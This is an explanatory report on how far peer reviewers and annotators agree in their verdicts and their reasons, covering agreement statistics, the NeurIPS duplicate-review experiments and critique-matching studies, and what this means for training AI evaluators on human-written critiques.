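# Disagreement between critics, and what it means for training AI evaluators on human-written critiques

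## Critiques, the AI evaluators trained on them, and measures of agreement

People who assess the same scientific paper, grant application or AI answer often reach different overall judgements. They differ even more in their reasons, and two readers who both reject a paper may do so on entirely different grounds. Journals and funding bodies have long dealt with such disagreement. It now matters to AI developers too, because they train models to assess the output of other models, partly on assessments written by people. If two careful annotators would name different faults in the same piece of work, the model learns from whichever of them happened to be given the task.

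Here, a *critique* is a written assessment of what is wrong (or right) with a piece of work and why. The *verdict* is the overall judgement that goes with it: a score, a preference between two answers, or a decision to accept or reject. A *critique item* is one criticism of one aspect of the work. For counting, a critique is a list of these items.

### What an AI evaluator does

An *AI evaluator* is a model that judges work, in particular the outputs of other models. Developers need evaluators because training a chatbot requires grading far more answers than people could read. In mathematics or programming, a simple program can often do the grading by checking whether the answer is right or the code runs, but a letter of condolence has no correct answer to check against. For tasks like this, the evaluator's verdict can serve as the reward, the number that training pushes the chatbot to increase.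 A scalar reward model produces only that number, while a *generative reward model* writes a critique before giving its verdict.

Critiques matter for oversight because a human supervisor cannot check a score on its own. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* that a low score for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is in an answer of several thousand words. A supervisor who has a critique can go to the passage, see whether the complaint holds, and distrust the verdict if it does not. A second model can also use the critique to repair the answer, and the NVIDIA team collected its data for this purpose.

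All of this assumes that the critique is sound, and a correct verdict is weak evidence of that, because an evaluator choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba, reports that when evaluators picked the right answer, their critiques were flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from 2025. The team counted a critique as flawed if it was too unlike the human annotator's, so some of these may be good critiques that identified a fault the annotator missed. When the team tested the method on 49 critiques labelled by hand, its better variants were right about nine times in ten.

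In this report, *critique supervision* means training on the content of critiques, not only on verdicts. Developers use human critiques for this in three ways. The first is to train a model to imitate them, as Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did after asking annotators to write two to ten sentences on each answer. The second is to use a human critique as a *reference critique*, which a program compares with the model's own critique; the Alibaba team rewards the model when the main points of the two match. The third is to extract a checklist. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a helper model on human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a particular answer should cover, and a second component then marks each point as covered, missing or misstated.

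### The parts of a critique item

Researchers who compare critiques first have to divide them into items, and their definitions of an item differ slightly. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) defines an item as one problem that needs one fix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. That study defines an item as one criticism of one specific aspect of a paper. It also splits each item into its *target* (the part of the work it is about), the *criticism* (what is wrong with that part) and the *evidence* (whatever supports the criticism, such as a quotation or an outside source).

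A made-up example shows why the split is useful. Someone asks an AI system how to store leftover rice. The system says to let the rice cool on the counter overnight and then put it in the fridge in a closed box, where it will keep for two weeks. It also says not to freeze the rice, because freezing ruins it. Two annotators both rate the answer "slightly helpful". Their items are as follows.

| Annotator | Target | Criticism | Evidence |
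|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Two weeks" in the fridge | Far too long | Food-safety guidance allows a few days |
| A | The answer as a whole | No advice on reheating | None |
| B | "Two weeks" in the fridge | No word on how to recognise spoiled rice | None |
| B | "Freezing ruins rice" | Untrue | Supermarkets sell frozen cooked rice |

Annotators A and B gave identical ratings, so someone who looked only at the ratings would see perfect agreement, but their reasons have nothing in common. Both objected to the sentence containing the two-week claim, but A thinks the number is wrong and B thinks the sentence is incomplete. A model trained on A's critique would learn to check the number, while one trained on B's would learn to ask for more detail.

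Neither annotator mentions the worst advice in the answer. Rice left out overnight can grow bacteria whose toxin survives reheating. This omission is a *shared error*, a mistake or omission that several critics have in common, so it never shows up as disagreement.

Whether two items count as "the same" is a matter of convention. Kim and colleagues count them as the same if they share target and criticism, even when the evidence differs. They took this rule from how their scientists talked about overlapping comments. Researchers can use such matches to compute *coverage*, the share of one critic's items that another critic also raises, and *overlap*, the number of shared items divided by the length of the shorter list. The two can differ a good deal. If critic A lists two items, critic B lists eight, and they have one in common, then B covers half of A's list, A covers an eighth of B's, and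 the overlap is one half. Gusev notes that overlap can therefore rise simply because people write shorter lists.

Such counts usually leave out praise. The original plan for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) was to match strengths as well as weaknesses, but one broad compliment from a Llama model matched six separate compliments in the human reviews. A complaint tends to be about one particular thing, so a vague comment is less likely to match it.

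Much of the research on these questions uses peer review, where several experts routinely write about the same paper. Their critiques are longer than those of most annotators. The human reviews that Kim and colleagues studied had a median of seven items, while NVIDIA's annotators could write at most 250 words. A short critique has room for only a few faults, so two annotators could name different faults just because they lacked space for more.

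### Measuring agreement on verdicts

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of cases in which two people give the same verdict. It makes agreement look better than it is, because people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Suppose two annotators sort 100 AI answers into acceptable and faulty, and most of the answers are acceptable because the system is good.

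| | B: acceptable | B: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 90 | 4 |
| A: faulty | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 answers out of 100. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for chance:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

P is the observed agreement. E is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own rates of "acceptable" and "faulty" but assigned the verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here each annotator calls 94% of the answers acceptable, so E = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, and kappa is 0.29. If the annotators had instead agreed on 46 acceptable and 46 faulty answers, with the same eight disagreements split evenly, P would still be 0.92, but E would drop to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.84.

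Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnosis, reports a pair of clinicians who agreed about one disorder in nine out of ten patients. Their kappa was exactly zero because one of them never diagnosed it.

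*Gwet's AC1*, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but a different E. Gwet reasoned that people agree by luck only when they are unsure and guess, so the correction should stay small when one verdict dominates. For two possible verdicts, E = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of cases that the raters put in one of the categories. E never exceeds 0.5. In the table, q is 0.06, E is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91. For the clinical trials, AC1 was 0.88.

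Both teams recommend AC1 (Gwet is a co-author of the psychiatric study). The low kappa at least partly reflects real disagreement, though, since the two annotators in the table agreed on only two of the ten answers that either of them called faulty. The kappa of 0.29 is more informative for a developer who wants to know whether annotators catch the same bad answers, while percent agreement is enough to estimate how many labels would stay the same with a different annotator. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting at least two measures and warn that kappa values from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the mix of cases.

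When the verdict is a score, the usual measure is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It estimates *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the work judged and not from who judged it:

ICC = variation between works / (variation between works + all other variation)

In *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, Bornmann (2014) explains that an ICC of 0.4 means differences between manuscripts account for 40% of the variance in ratings, and two ratings of the same manuscript correlate at 0.4 on average. The ICC has several versions, and a reported value means little unless the researchers say which one they used. Suppose annotator A scores four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and annotator B scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The version that measures consistency is 1, because B's scores are always exactly one point lower than A's, but the version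 that measures absolute agreement is 0.77. Researchers can also report the reliability of one critic's scores or of the average over several critics. If a single critic's scores have an ICC of 0.4, the mean of three such critics' scores has an ICC of 0.67.

*Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is now the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two verdicts. For plain categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores, one can square the difference, so that a 5 against a 1 counts sixteen times as much as a 5 against a 4. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) explains that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. This suits annotation projects, where thousands of people each see a small part of the data. By convention, an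 alpha of 0.80 is satisfactory and anything below 0.67 is too low to rely on. The paradox affects alpha as well as kappa, and both are 0.29 for the table above.

Low agreement among people also limits what a test of an AI evaluator can show. If one annotator in five prefers the weaker of two answers, an evaluator that always picks the better one will match a single annotator's label only 80% of the time. The *noise ceiling* is the highest agreement that a perfect evaluator could reach with noisy human judgements.

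### Why these measures do not fit lists of faults

Kappa is hard to apply to critique items because it requires counting the faults that both critics raised, those that only A raised, those that only B raised, and those that neither raised. With verdicts, the last count is the number of answers that both annotators accepted, but with free text it would be the number of possible faults that both critics considered, or could have considered, and rightly left out. Nobody has a list of those faults.

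Percentage agreement and kappa both depend heavily on the missing count, the number of possible faults that neither critic raised. The same table could describe two critiques of one answer that share two faults and each raise four others. If the only possible faults are the ten that somebody raised, the critics agree on 20% of them and kappa is −0.67. With 90 further faults that neither raised, agreement is 92% and kappa is 0.29, as before. With 990 such faults, agreement passes 99% and kappa is 0.33. As the count grows, kappa approaches one third, which is also what overlap and coverage give for these two critiques (two shared items out of six). Researchers therefore compare critiques by overlap and coverage, which don't require the missing count.

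In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many issues reviewers leave unmentioned. They use a method from ecology that estimates how many species a sample has missed, based on how many appeared only once or twice. For papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that an ever larger group of similar reviewers would eventually raise. That total is an imperfect measure of the papers' faults because it includes false complaints and leaves out any fault that the whole group would overlook.

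The standard measures become usable again with *adjudication*, in which further judges decide whether each criticism is valid and important, because every item on a fixed list then gets a verdict. Kim and colleagues had two scientists independently judge each of 908 items. The pairs agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. They call the AC1 "almost perfect", using a scale that was designed for kappa and that Geijer and colleagues consider inappropriate for AC1. If the two scientists in a pair were about equally strict, the published figures imply that both rejected a criticism as incorrect in only about 4% of cases, while just one did in 14%. So when at least one scientist thought a criticism was wrong, both did roughly one time in five.

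## How far peer reviewers agree on the verdict

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions. This comes close to rerunning the whole review process, since both committees had the same papers, instructions and deadlines.

### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers at random into two committees. They divided the area chairs (senior researchers who steer each paper to a decision) by hand so that both committees had experts in every field. Each paper had at least three reviewers from each committee. Four papers dropped out, and the committees decided on the other 166 as follows.

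| | Committee 1: accept | Committee 1: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2: accept | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2: reject | 21 | 101 |

The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 papers, or 26%. This was roughly what people expected. Before the results came out, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in an online forecast was around 30%. But many of them were surprised that about half of the accepted papers would have been different with the other committee in charge. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted.

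Kappa is a third way to put it. Two committees that each accept about 26% of papers at random would agree 61% of the time, and these two agreed 74% of the time:

κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) = 0.33

These are one result seen three ways. If both committees accept the same share *a* of the papers, then

share of papers with opposite decisions = 2a(1 − a)(1 − κ)

share of accepted papers that the other committee rejects = (1 − a)(1 − κ)

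In the first formula, 2a(1 − a) is the disagreement that chance would produce, and 1 − κ is the fraction of it that remains. Dividing the first formula by 2a, the combined size of the two acceptance lists, gives the second, because a paper that receives opposite decisions appears on only one list.

The two percentages differ more when the acceptance rate is low. If kappa stays at 0.33 and the committees accept half of the papers, both percentages are about 33%. If they accept one paper in twenty, they disagree on only 6% of papers, yet each rejects 64% of the papers the other accepts. The same conference can therefore look consistent or arbitrary depending on which percentage someone quotes. In his talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence explains that a selective conference has many more papers it could wrongly accept than papers it could wrongly reject. The cut-off also often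 falls where many papers are similar in quality, so a small difference of opinion changes many decisions.

The figure of one half is a rough estimate because it comes from only 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that a different committee would also have accepted between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. The area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates and may have treated them differently.

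The second experiment was larger and hid the duplicates from the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers 882 papers from the 2021 conference, with a different pair of committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% that random decisions would have produced. Kappa was 0.35. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, which count as agreement to reject. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier, but the experiment found no evidence of this.

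Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened with other cut-offs. Area chairs had marked the papers that could move up or down a category, and the committees had chosen a few accepted papers for talks.

| Papers accepted | Share accepted | Opposite decisions | Accepted papers the other committee rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks | 3% | 5% | 89% | 0.08 |
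| Without the weakest accepted papers | 16% | 20% | 63% | 0.25 |
| Actual decisions | 23% | 23% | 51% | 0.35 |
| With the strongest rejected papers | 34% | 29% | 43% | 0.35 |

Kappa drops when the conference becomes very selective, partly for arithmetic reasons. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59, and if scores follow a bell curve, that correlation implies a kappa of about 0.37 at the actual cut-off and 0.23 at the strictest one. On that basis, the committees would have chosen about seven of the same papers for talks, but they chose three. The shortfall could be chance, or people may differ more about which papers will interest a broad audience, which was one of the criteria for talks.

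Annotators who choose between two AI answers are like a conference that accepts half of its papers, so the percentages stay close together. Annotators who flag rare problems are closer to the top row. At NeurIPS, for example, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other set flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Many of the opposite decisions were narrow. The 23% falls to 16% if opposite decisions count as agreement whenever either committee's decision was narrow. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. On 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions.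 The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers they replied only to the more favourable committee.

### From committees to single reviewers

A committee's decision draws on several reviewers, while a training label or reference critique may come from one annotator. Agreement between individual reviewers, which is lower than agreement between committees, is therefore the better comparison.

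Cortes and Lawrence estimated reviewer agreement with a model that splits each score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). With leniency removed, about half of the variation in scores was shared, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers. If single scores correlate at 0.50, averages over three reviewers should correlate at 0.75, because averaging reduces the effect of personal opinion. The two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55, though Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the model's estimate of 0.50.

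The correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer, and the 2021 correlation implies about 0.32. The model's estimate was probably higher because reviewers on the same committee discuss the papers, which makes their scores more alike. The lower estimates also fit the decisions better. A simulation based on the model predicted that a second committee would accept about 62% of the papers accepted by the first. The 2014 sample was too small to rule this out, but in 2021 the figure was only 49%.

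Journal reviewers show a similar level of agreement. Bornmann summarises his meta-analysis with Mutz and Daniel of 48 studies of journal peer review, which found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. The two figures are compatible, because plain kappa treats a near miss as a complete disagreement, and sorting scores into "accept" and "reject" discards information. For example, if two reviewers' scores are bell-shaped and have a correlation of 0.34, and each reviewer accepts a quarter of the papers, their kappa is only about 0.2.

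Agreement can be low even when reviewers are asked to leave aside importance and novelty, which are partly matters of taste. The journal *PLOS ONE* asks its reviewers to judge only whether the science is sound. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) analysed 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to the journal. Reviewers chose between accept, minor revision, major revision and reject. In the first round, before they could see each other's reports, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.19. The researchers had randomly altered 3% of the decisions to protect privacy, which would lower alpha only slightly.

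The closer comparison with the meta-analysis is between ICCs, which were 0.19 at *PLOS ONE* and 0.34 for journals in general, so the reviewers who judged only soundness agreed less than usual. Teplitskiy and colleagues call their alpha strikingly similar to the meta-analysis's kappa of 0.17, but alpha, unlike that kappa, gives partial credit for near misses. The low agreement at *PLOS ONE* makes it doubtful that taste explains most of the disagreement. It doesn't show that a narrower question makes agreement worse, because some reviewers may have ignored the instruction to judge only soundness, and nobody had the same manuscripts reviewed under ordinary criteria. A developer who asks annotators to judge only factual correctness can't assume that they will agree, although it is far easier to check a date in a chatbot's answer than the soundness of a neuroscience experiment.

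### Grants, and the exception of Marie Curie

Reviewers of grant applications have to predict how research will turn out, which should be harder than judging a finished paper. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, cite ICCs of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. The Austrian figures may describe the average of several reviewers' scores, so they don't show that Austria has better reviewers.

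In Hesselberg and colleagues' data from a Norwegian health foundation, the average of three reviewers' scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.33 in 2017 and 0.43 in 2018. These values correspond to only 0.14 and 0.20 for a single reviewer.

The EU's Marie Curie grants for researchers look like an exception. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals. Three experts had independently scored each one from 0 to 100. Pina and colleagues calculated the average distance of each proposal's three scores from their mean. The median across proposals was 5.4 points, and they conclude that agreement was high.

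The experts used only part of the 100-point scale, so a median disagreement of 5.4 points is larger than it sounds. Final scores averaged 80, with a standard deviation of 11. By a rough calculation from that spread, shuffling the scores among the proposals would have produced a median of 7 to 9 points, so the experts did modestly better than chance. Pina and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.67, without saying whether it is for one expert or for the average of three. It must be for the average, because two experts' scores on any one criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. One expert's reliability was therefore about 0.40.

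The table shows the main figures converted to the reliability of a single reviewer's score. Where the original figure is for an average of several reviewers' scores, the conversion assumes three reviewers.

| Setting | Reported figure | What it describes | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 0.55 | Two committees' average scores | 0.29 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 0.59 | Two committees' average scores | 0.32 |
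| Journals, mean of the meta-analysis | 0.34 | Single reviewers | 0.34 |
| *PLOS ONE*, soundness only | 0.19 | Single reviewers | 0.19 |
| Norwegian health foundation | 0.33 and 0.43 | Average of three | 0.14 and 0.20 |
| Marie Curie grants | 0.67 | Average of three | 0.40 |

Marie Curie still ranks highest, but by a smaller margin. Its remaining lead may reflect better reviewing or a more varied set of proposals, since reliability depends on both. Suppose reviewers' personal opinions add a variance of 2 to their scores. If the quality of the submissions has a variance of 4, the ICC is 0.67. If someone first removes the weak submissions and the variance in quality drops to 1, the ICC falls to 0.33, although the reviewers are just as good.

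F1000Prime is a service in which experts recommend published biomedical papers. Its members rate papers as good, very good or exceptional, so they rate only papers they liked. Such a narrow range of quality tends to lower measured agreement. Bornmann found an ICC of 0.21 for papers with two recommendations, even though the second expert could read what the first had written. A wide range can mislead AI developers by raising agreement. If a test set pairs excellent answers with terrible ones, even careless annotators will agree on most of it.

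### Weak applications and strong ones

Some researchers think that reviewers are good at recognising bad work and disagree mainly about what is excellent. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, report results that seem to support this view clearly. They studied 725 applications for biomedical funding, each scored from 1 (best) to 5 by two reviewers who did not confer. The ICC for one reviewer was 0.23. Gallo and colleagues called an application fundable if its average score was better than 2.0, which was true of the top 15%. Both reviewers' scores fell on the same side of that line for 81–82% of the unfundable applications but only 33–35% of the fundable ones.

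The choice of cut-off could produce most of this gap. Two reviewers who give an application 3.0 and 4.5 are far apart but agree that it is unfundable. If they give it 1.7 and 2.1, they nearly agree, but they count as disagreeing about a fundable application because the cut-off falls between their scores. Most weak applications score far from the cut-off, while the strong ones fall in a narrow band next to it. A simple model with the same spread of scores, in which reviewers are equally noisy about every application, predicts agreement of about 76% for unfundable applications and 43% for fundable ones, a gap roughly two thirds the size of the observed one.

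In the actual scores, however, reviewers disagreed more about the weak applications, differing by about 1.0 point on those and 0.6 on the strong ones. Pina and colleagues likewise found that the Marie Curie experts disagreed more about proposals with low scores. These results don't prove that reviewers are better at judging strong work, because scores near the end of a scale have little room to differ. If three experts give a proposal an average of 95 out of 100, none of them can have scored it below 85.

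The NeurIPS decisions have the same asymmetry for the same reason. In 2014, each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted, but accepted only about 17% of those the other rejected. When committees reject three papers in four, they will agree on many rejections even if they are no better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The pattern should reverse where most verdicts are favourable. Pina and colleagues mention a general medical journal whose reviewers agreed on 84% of acceptances and 31% of rejections, but they do not say how often the reviewers recommended acceptance.

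Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with later citations, a test that doesn't depend on reviewers agreeing. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations seven years later (a correlation of 0.22). Among accepted papers there was no significant correlation (0.05). They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. But the accepted papers all came from roughly the top quarter, and a correlation shrinks when the scores cover a narrower range. Reviewers may still be better at identifying poor papers than good ones, but these studies can't establish it, and most of the evidence for it would look much the same if they weren't.

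## How far peer reviewers give the same reasons

Since at least 1990, researchers have also compared the reasons reviewers give for their verdicts, at first by reading the reviews and more recently with language models. Published figures for the overlap between two reviewers include 3%, 12% and 26%, and the oldest finding is that they usually have nothing in common. Some of this variation arises because studies count overlap differently, and some because they use different standards for when two criticisms are the same.

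### Studies without language models

Fiske and Fogg (1990), in *But the Reviewers Are Making Different Criticisms of My Paper!*, identified the criticisms in 402 reviews of 153 psychology papers. Two reviews of the same paper typically had no criticisms in common. Armstrong and Hubbard (1991), in *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?*, took this as evidence that reviewers rarely agree. They warned editors against requiring consensus, because earlier research suggested that this would keep controversial findings out of journals.

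In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. They collected scores and written critiques from 43 reviewers for a group of 25 applications. All reviewers had the same instructions, but the team found no agreement in either the scores or the critiques.

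"No agreement" in the critiques means something different in the NIH study than in the psychology study. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, an account from the researchers' university, UW–Madison, the team recorded the number and type of strengths and weaknesses that each reviewer listed. Such counts show whether reviewers find an application about equally flawed, but not whether they name the same flaws. Two reviewers who each list five weaknesses agree on the count even if no weakness is on both lists, while a reviewer who lists ten may include all three that a colleague found.

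The applications were also unusually similar in quality. According to UW–Madison, all had received NIH funding, some straight away and the others after a revision, so there were no really weak applications for the reviewers to agree about. Reviewers would probably have shown some agreement on a wider range of applications.

Pier and colleagues add to the research on verdicts by comparing each critique with its score. Individual reviewers were consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses. Suppose reviewer A takes off one point for every weakness and reviewer B takes off one point for every three. If both find the same three weaknesses in an application, A takes off three points and B takes off one, for identical reasons. Severity may explain some of the differences the study found, since one fatal flaw should lower a score more than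 five quibbles. If annotators convert faults into scores as differently as these reviewers did, a generative reward model can identify exactly the faults an annotator identified and still give a different score.

### Matching criticisms in *Nature* reviews

To find out whether reviewers name the same faults, Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, using the official reviews of the 82 papers in their study, most of them from *Nature Communications*. They included at most three reviewers per paper and only first-round reviews, which all concern the same version of a manuscript.

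The team split the reviews into items by hand, following the reviewers' layout. A bullet point, a new paragraph or a word such as "First" usually marks a new item. This produced an average of 8.8 items per review, with 72 in the longest. The method makes it fairly clear where an item starts, but the size of an item depends on the reviewer's habits, since three complaints in one bullet point count as one item.

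The reviews contained 19,901 pairs of items from two different human reviewers of the same paper, too many to compare by hand, so the team used GPT-5.4. For each pair, the model received both items and the paper's text, images and supplementary material, then chose one of four labels: different targets; the same target but different criticisms; the same target and criticism but different evidence; or the same target, criticism and evidence. The last two labels count as a match.

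Kim and colleagues checked the model on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. GPT-5.4 found 61 of the 70 true matches and wrongly matched three of the other 94 pairs. The team then used these error rates to correct the results:

corrected rate = (raw rate − 0.032) / 0.840

Here 0.032 is the false-match rate (three in 94), and 0.840 is the share of true matches the model found (0.871) minus that rate. For pairs of human reviewers, the correction lowers the share of matching pairs from 6.0% to 3.4%. Another 8.4% of pairs share only the target, and 88.3% have different targets.

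The correction nearly halves the result, but it depends on three false matches among 94 pairs. With one false match, the same formula would have given 5.7%, and with five, less than 1%. The team's own 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.7%. None of the 164 pairs contained two items from human reviewers. The team built the set from scientists' remarks about AI-written reviews, and it acknowledges that it could only assume the same error rates for human pairs.

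The correction may also be too strong. In the hand-labelled set, 29% of the non-matching pairs shared a target, compared with about 9% of the non-matching pairs from human reviewers. Complaints about the same figure are presumably easier to confuse than complaints about different parts of a paper. If so, the model made false matches less often in the full data than in the test, and the true rate is nearer to 6%.

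Kim and colleagues also calculated coverage, the share of one reviewer's items that another reviewer also raised. Between human reviewers, it averaged 25.8%, or 43.8% if two items need only share a target to count as a match.

### Matching criticisms at ICLR and elsewhere

Gusev analysed far more reviews by using a language model, GPT-6 Luna, for both the splitting and the matching. The largest collection comes from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. For 2026, it contains 75,674 reviews of 19,461 papers, including papers that the authors later withdrew.

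In the first step, the model receives a single review and lists the problems the reviewer raises, each with a short quotation and a one-sentence paraphrase. Its instructions are to skip praise, count a question only if it implies a defect, merge passages that restate the same problem, and divide a long bullet point only if the parts need different fixes.

In the second step, the model receives the lists from all reviews of one paper, but not the reviews or the paper. It sorts the criticisms by target and then groups those that the authors could answer with one fix or one reply. If two reviewers each object that a comparison is missing, but name different rival methods, their criticisms share a target but count as two problems, because the authors would have to run two comparisons. In unclear cases, the model has to keep the criticisms separate. A group may contain at most one criticism from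 each review.

Gusev checked the splitting against human work, including the 1,930 items from the *Nature* reviews. The model quoted from 96.7% of those items, and only 0.7% of its criticisms lay outside all of them. It split the reviews more finely, producing about three more criticisms per review than the hand-made lists.

Gusev had no human judgments to check the matching against, because no public dataset shows which criticisms in different reviews people consider the same. Instead, Gusev had three other models group the same lists and took their majority vote on each pair. GPT-6 Luna found 78% of the matches that the majority accepted, and the majority accepted 84% of the matches that Luna made. This comparison can reveal errors that one model makes alone, but not errors that all four make.

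As a further test, Gusev combined one review from each of four 2026 ICLR papers and found an overlap of 0.2%. This suggests that the model rarely merges unrelated complaints, although complaints about the same paper are more alike and easier to confuse.

The overlap between reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2026 was 12.0%. The measured overlap depends somewhat on the model. When each of the four models did both steps for a sample of 510 papers from various venues, the average overlap was 10.9%, 11.1%, 14.7% and 14.8%. For an individual paper, two models' results differed by an average of about 5.5 percentage points, so the method is much better suited to averages than to single papers.

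A detector flagged 44.6% of the 2026 reviews as written or edited by a language model. The overlap between two unflagged reviews was 10.8%, compared with 9.2% to 10.5% in 2020–2022, before ChatGPT. The older figures come from final reviews and the 2026 figures from reviews still under discussion, so small differences between the periods mean little. A fair estimate of the overlap between human reviewers at ICLR, by this method, is about a tenth. Overlap rose steeply in 2027.

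Overlap was similar at other venues. At NeurIPS, it stayed between 8.0% and 9.1% from 2021 to 2025. Among journals and publishing platforms in physics, medicine, biology and geoscience, average overlap ranged from 7.6% to 12.6%.

The review form also raises overlap slightly. ICLR's 2023 form had a field that asked every reviewer to comment on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. When Gusev deleted that field from the reviews, overlap fell by 1.1 points. Deleting a different field from the 2024 reviews lowered it by only 0.2 points. An annotation form that directs everyone to the same aspects of an AI answer would probably raise measured agreement too.

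### From 26% to 3%

Kim and colleagues' coverage of 25.8% and their pair rate of 3.4% sound like different findings, but the coverage implies a pair rate close to the one they found. Each item in one review forms a pair with every item in the other review. If it can match only one of them, then

pair rate = coverage / number of items in the other review

With 8.8 items per review, a coverage of 25.8% implies a pair rate of 2.9%.

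The pair rate falls as the lists grow, even if the reviewers agree just as much. In the following example, two reviewers write lists of equal length and always share a quarter of their items.

| Items per reviewer | Shared items | Coverage and overlap | Possible pairs | Pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 16 | 6.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 64 | 3.1% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 256 | 1.6% |

Even two reviewers with identical lists of nine items would match on only 9 of 81 pairs, or 11%. A finding that 97% of pairs do not match is therefore much weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. The pair rate is useful for comparing groups whose lists are equally long, but it is a poor measure of how much two people agree.

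The formula doesn't work for targets. A coverage of 43.8% would imply that 5% of pairs share a target, but the actual figure is about 12%. Reviewers often make several criticisms of the same experiment or figure, so one item can share its target with several items in the other review.

Coverage is no more certain than the pair rate, because both depend on the same GPT-5.4 labels. If the uncorrected pair rate of 6.0% were right, up to about half of a reviewer's items could have a counterpart in another review.

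### The remaining gap between the two studies

Gusev reports that ICLR 2026 reviews contained an average of 7.2 criticisms each, and that two reviewers shared an average of 0.61 criticisms. These averages give rough estimates of coverage and a pair rate for ICLR. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated from averages.

| | Kim and colleagues, *Nature* journals | Gusev, ICLR 2026 |
|---|---|---|
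| Items per review | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Items that two reviewers share | about 2.3 | 0.61 |
| Coverage | 25.8% | about 8.5% |
| Overlap | at least about 26% | 12.0% |
| Pair rate | 3.4% | about 1.2% |

On coverage or on the pair rate, the *Nature* figure is about three times the ICLR figure. The published figures, 25.8% for *Nature* and 12.0% for ICLR, understate the difference, making it look about twofold. Overlap uses only the shorter list, so it can never be lower than the average coverage of the two lists.

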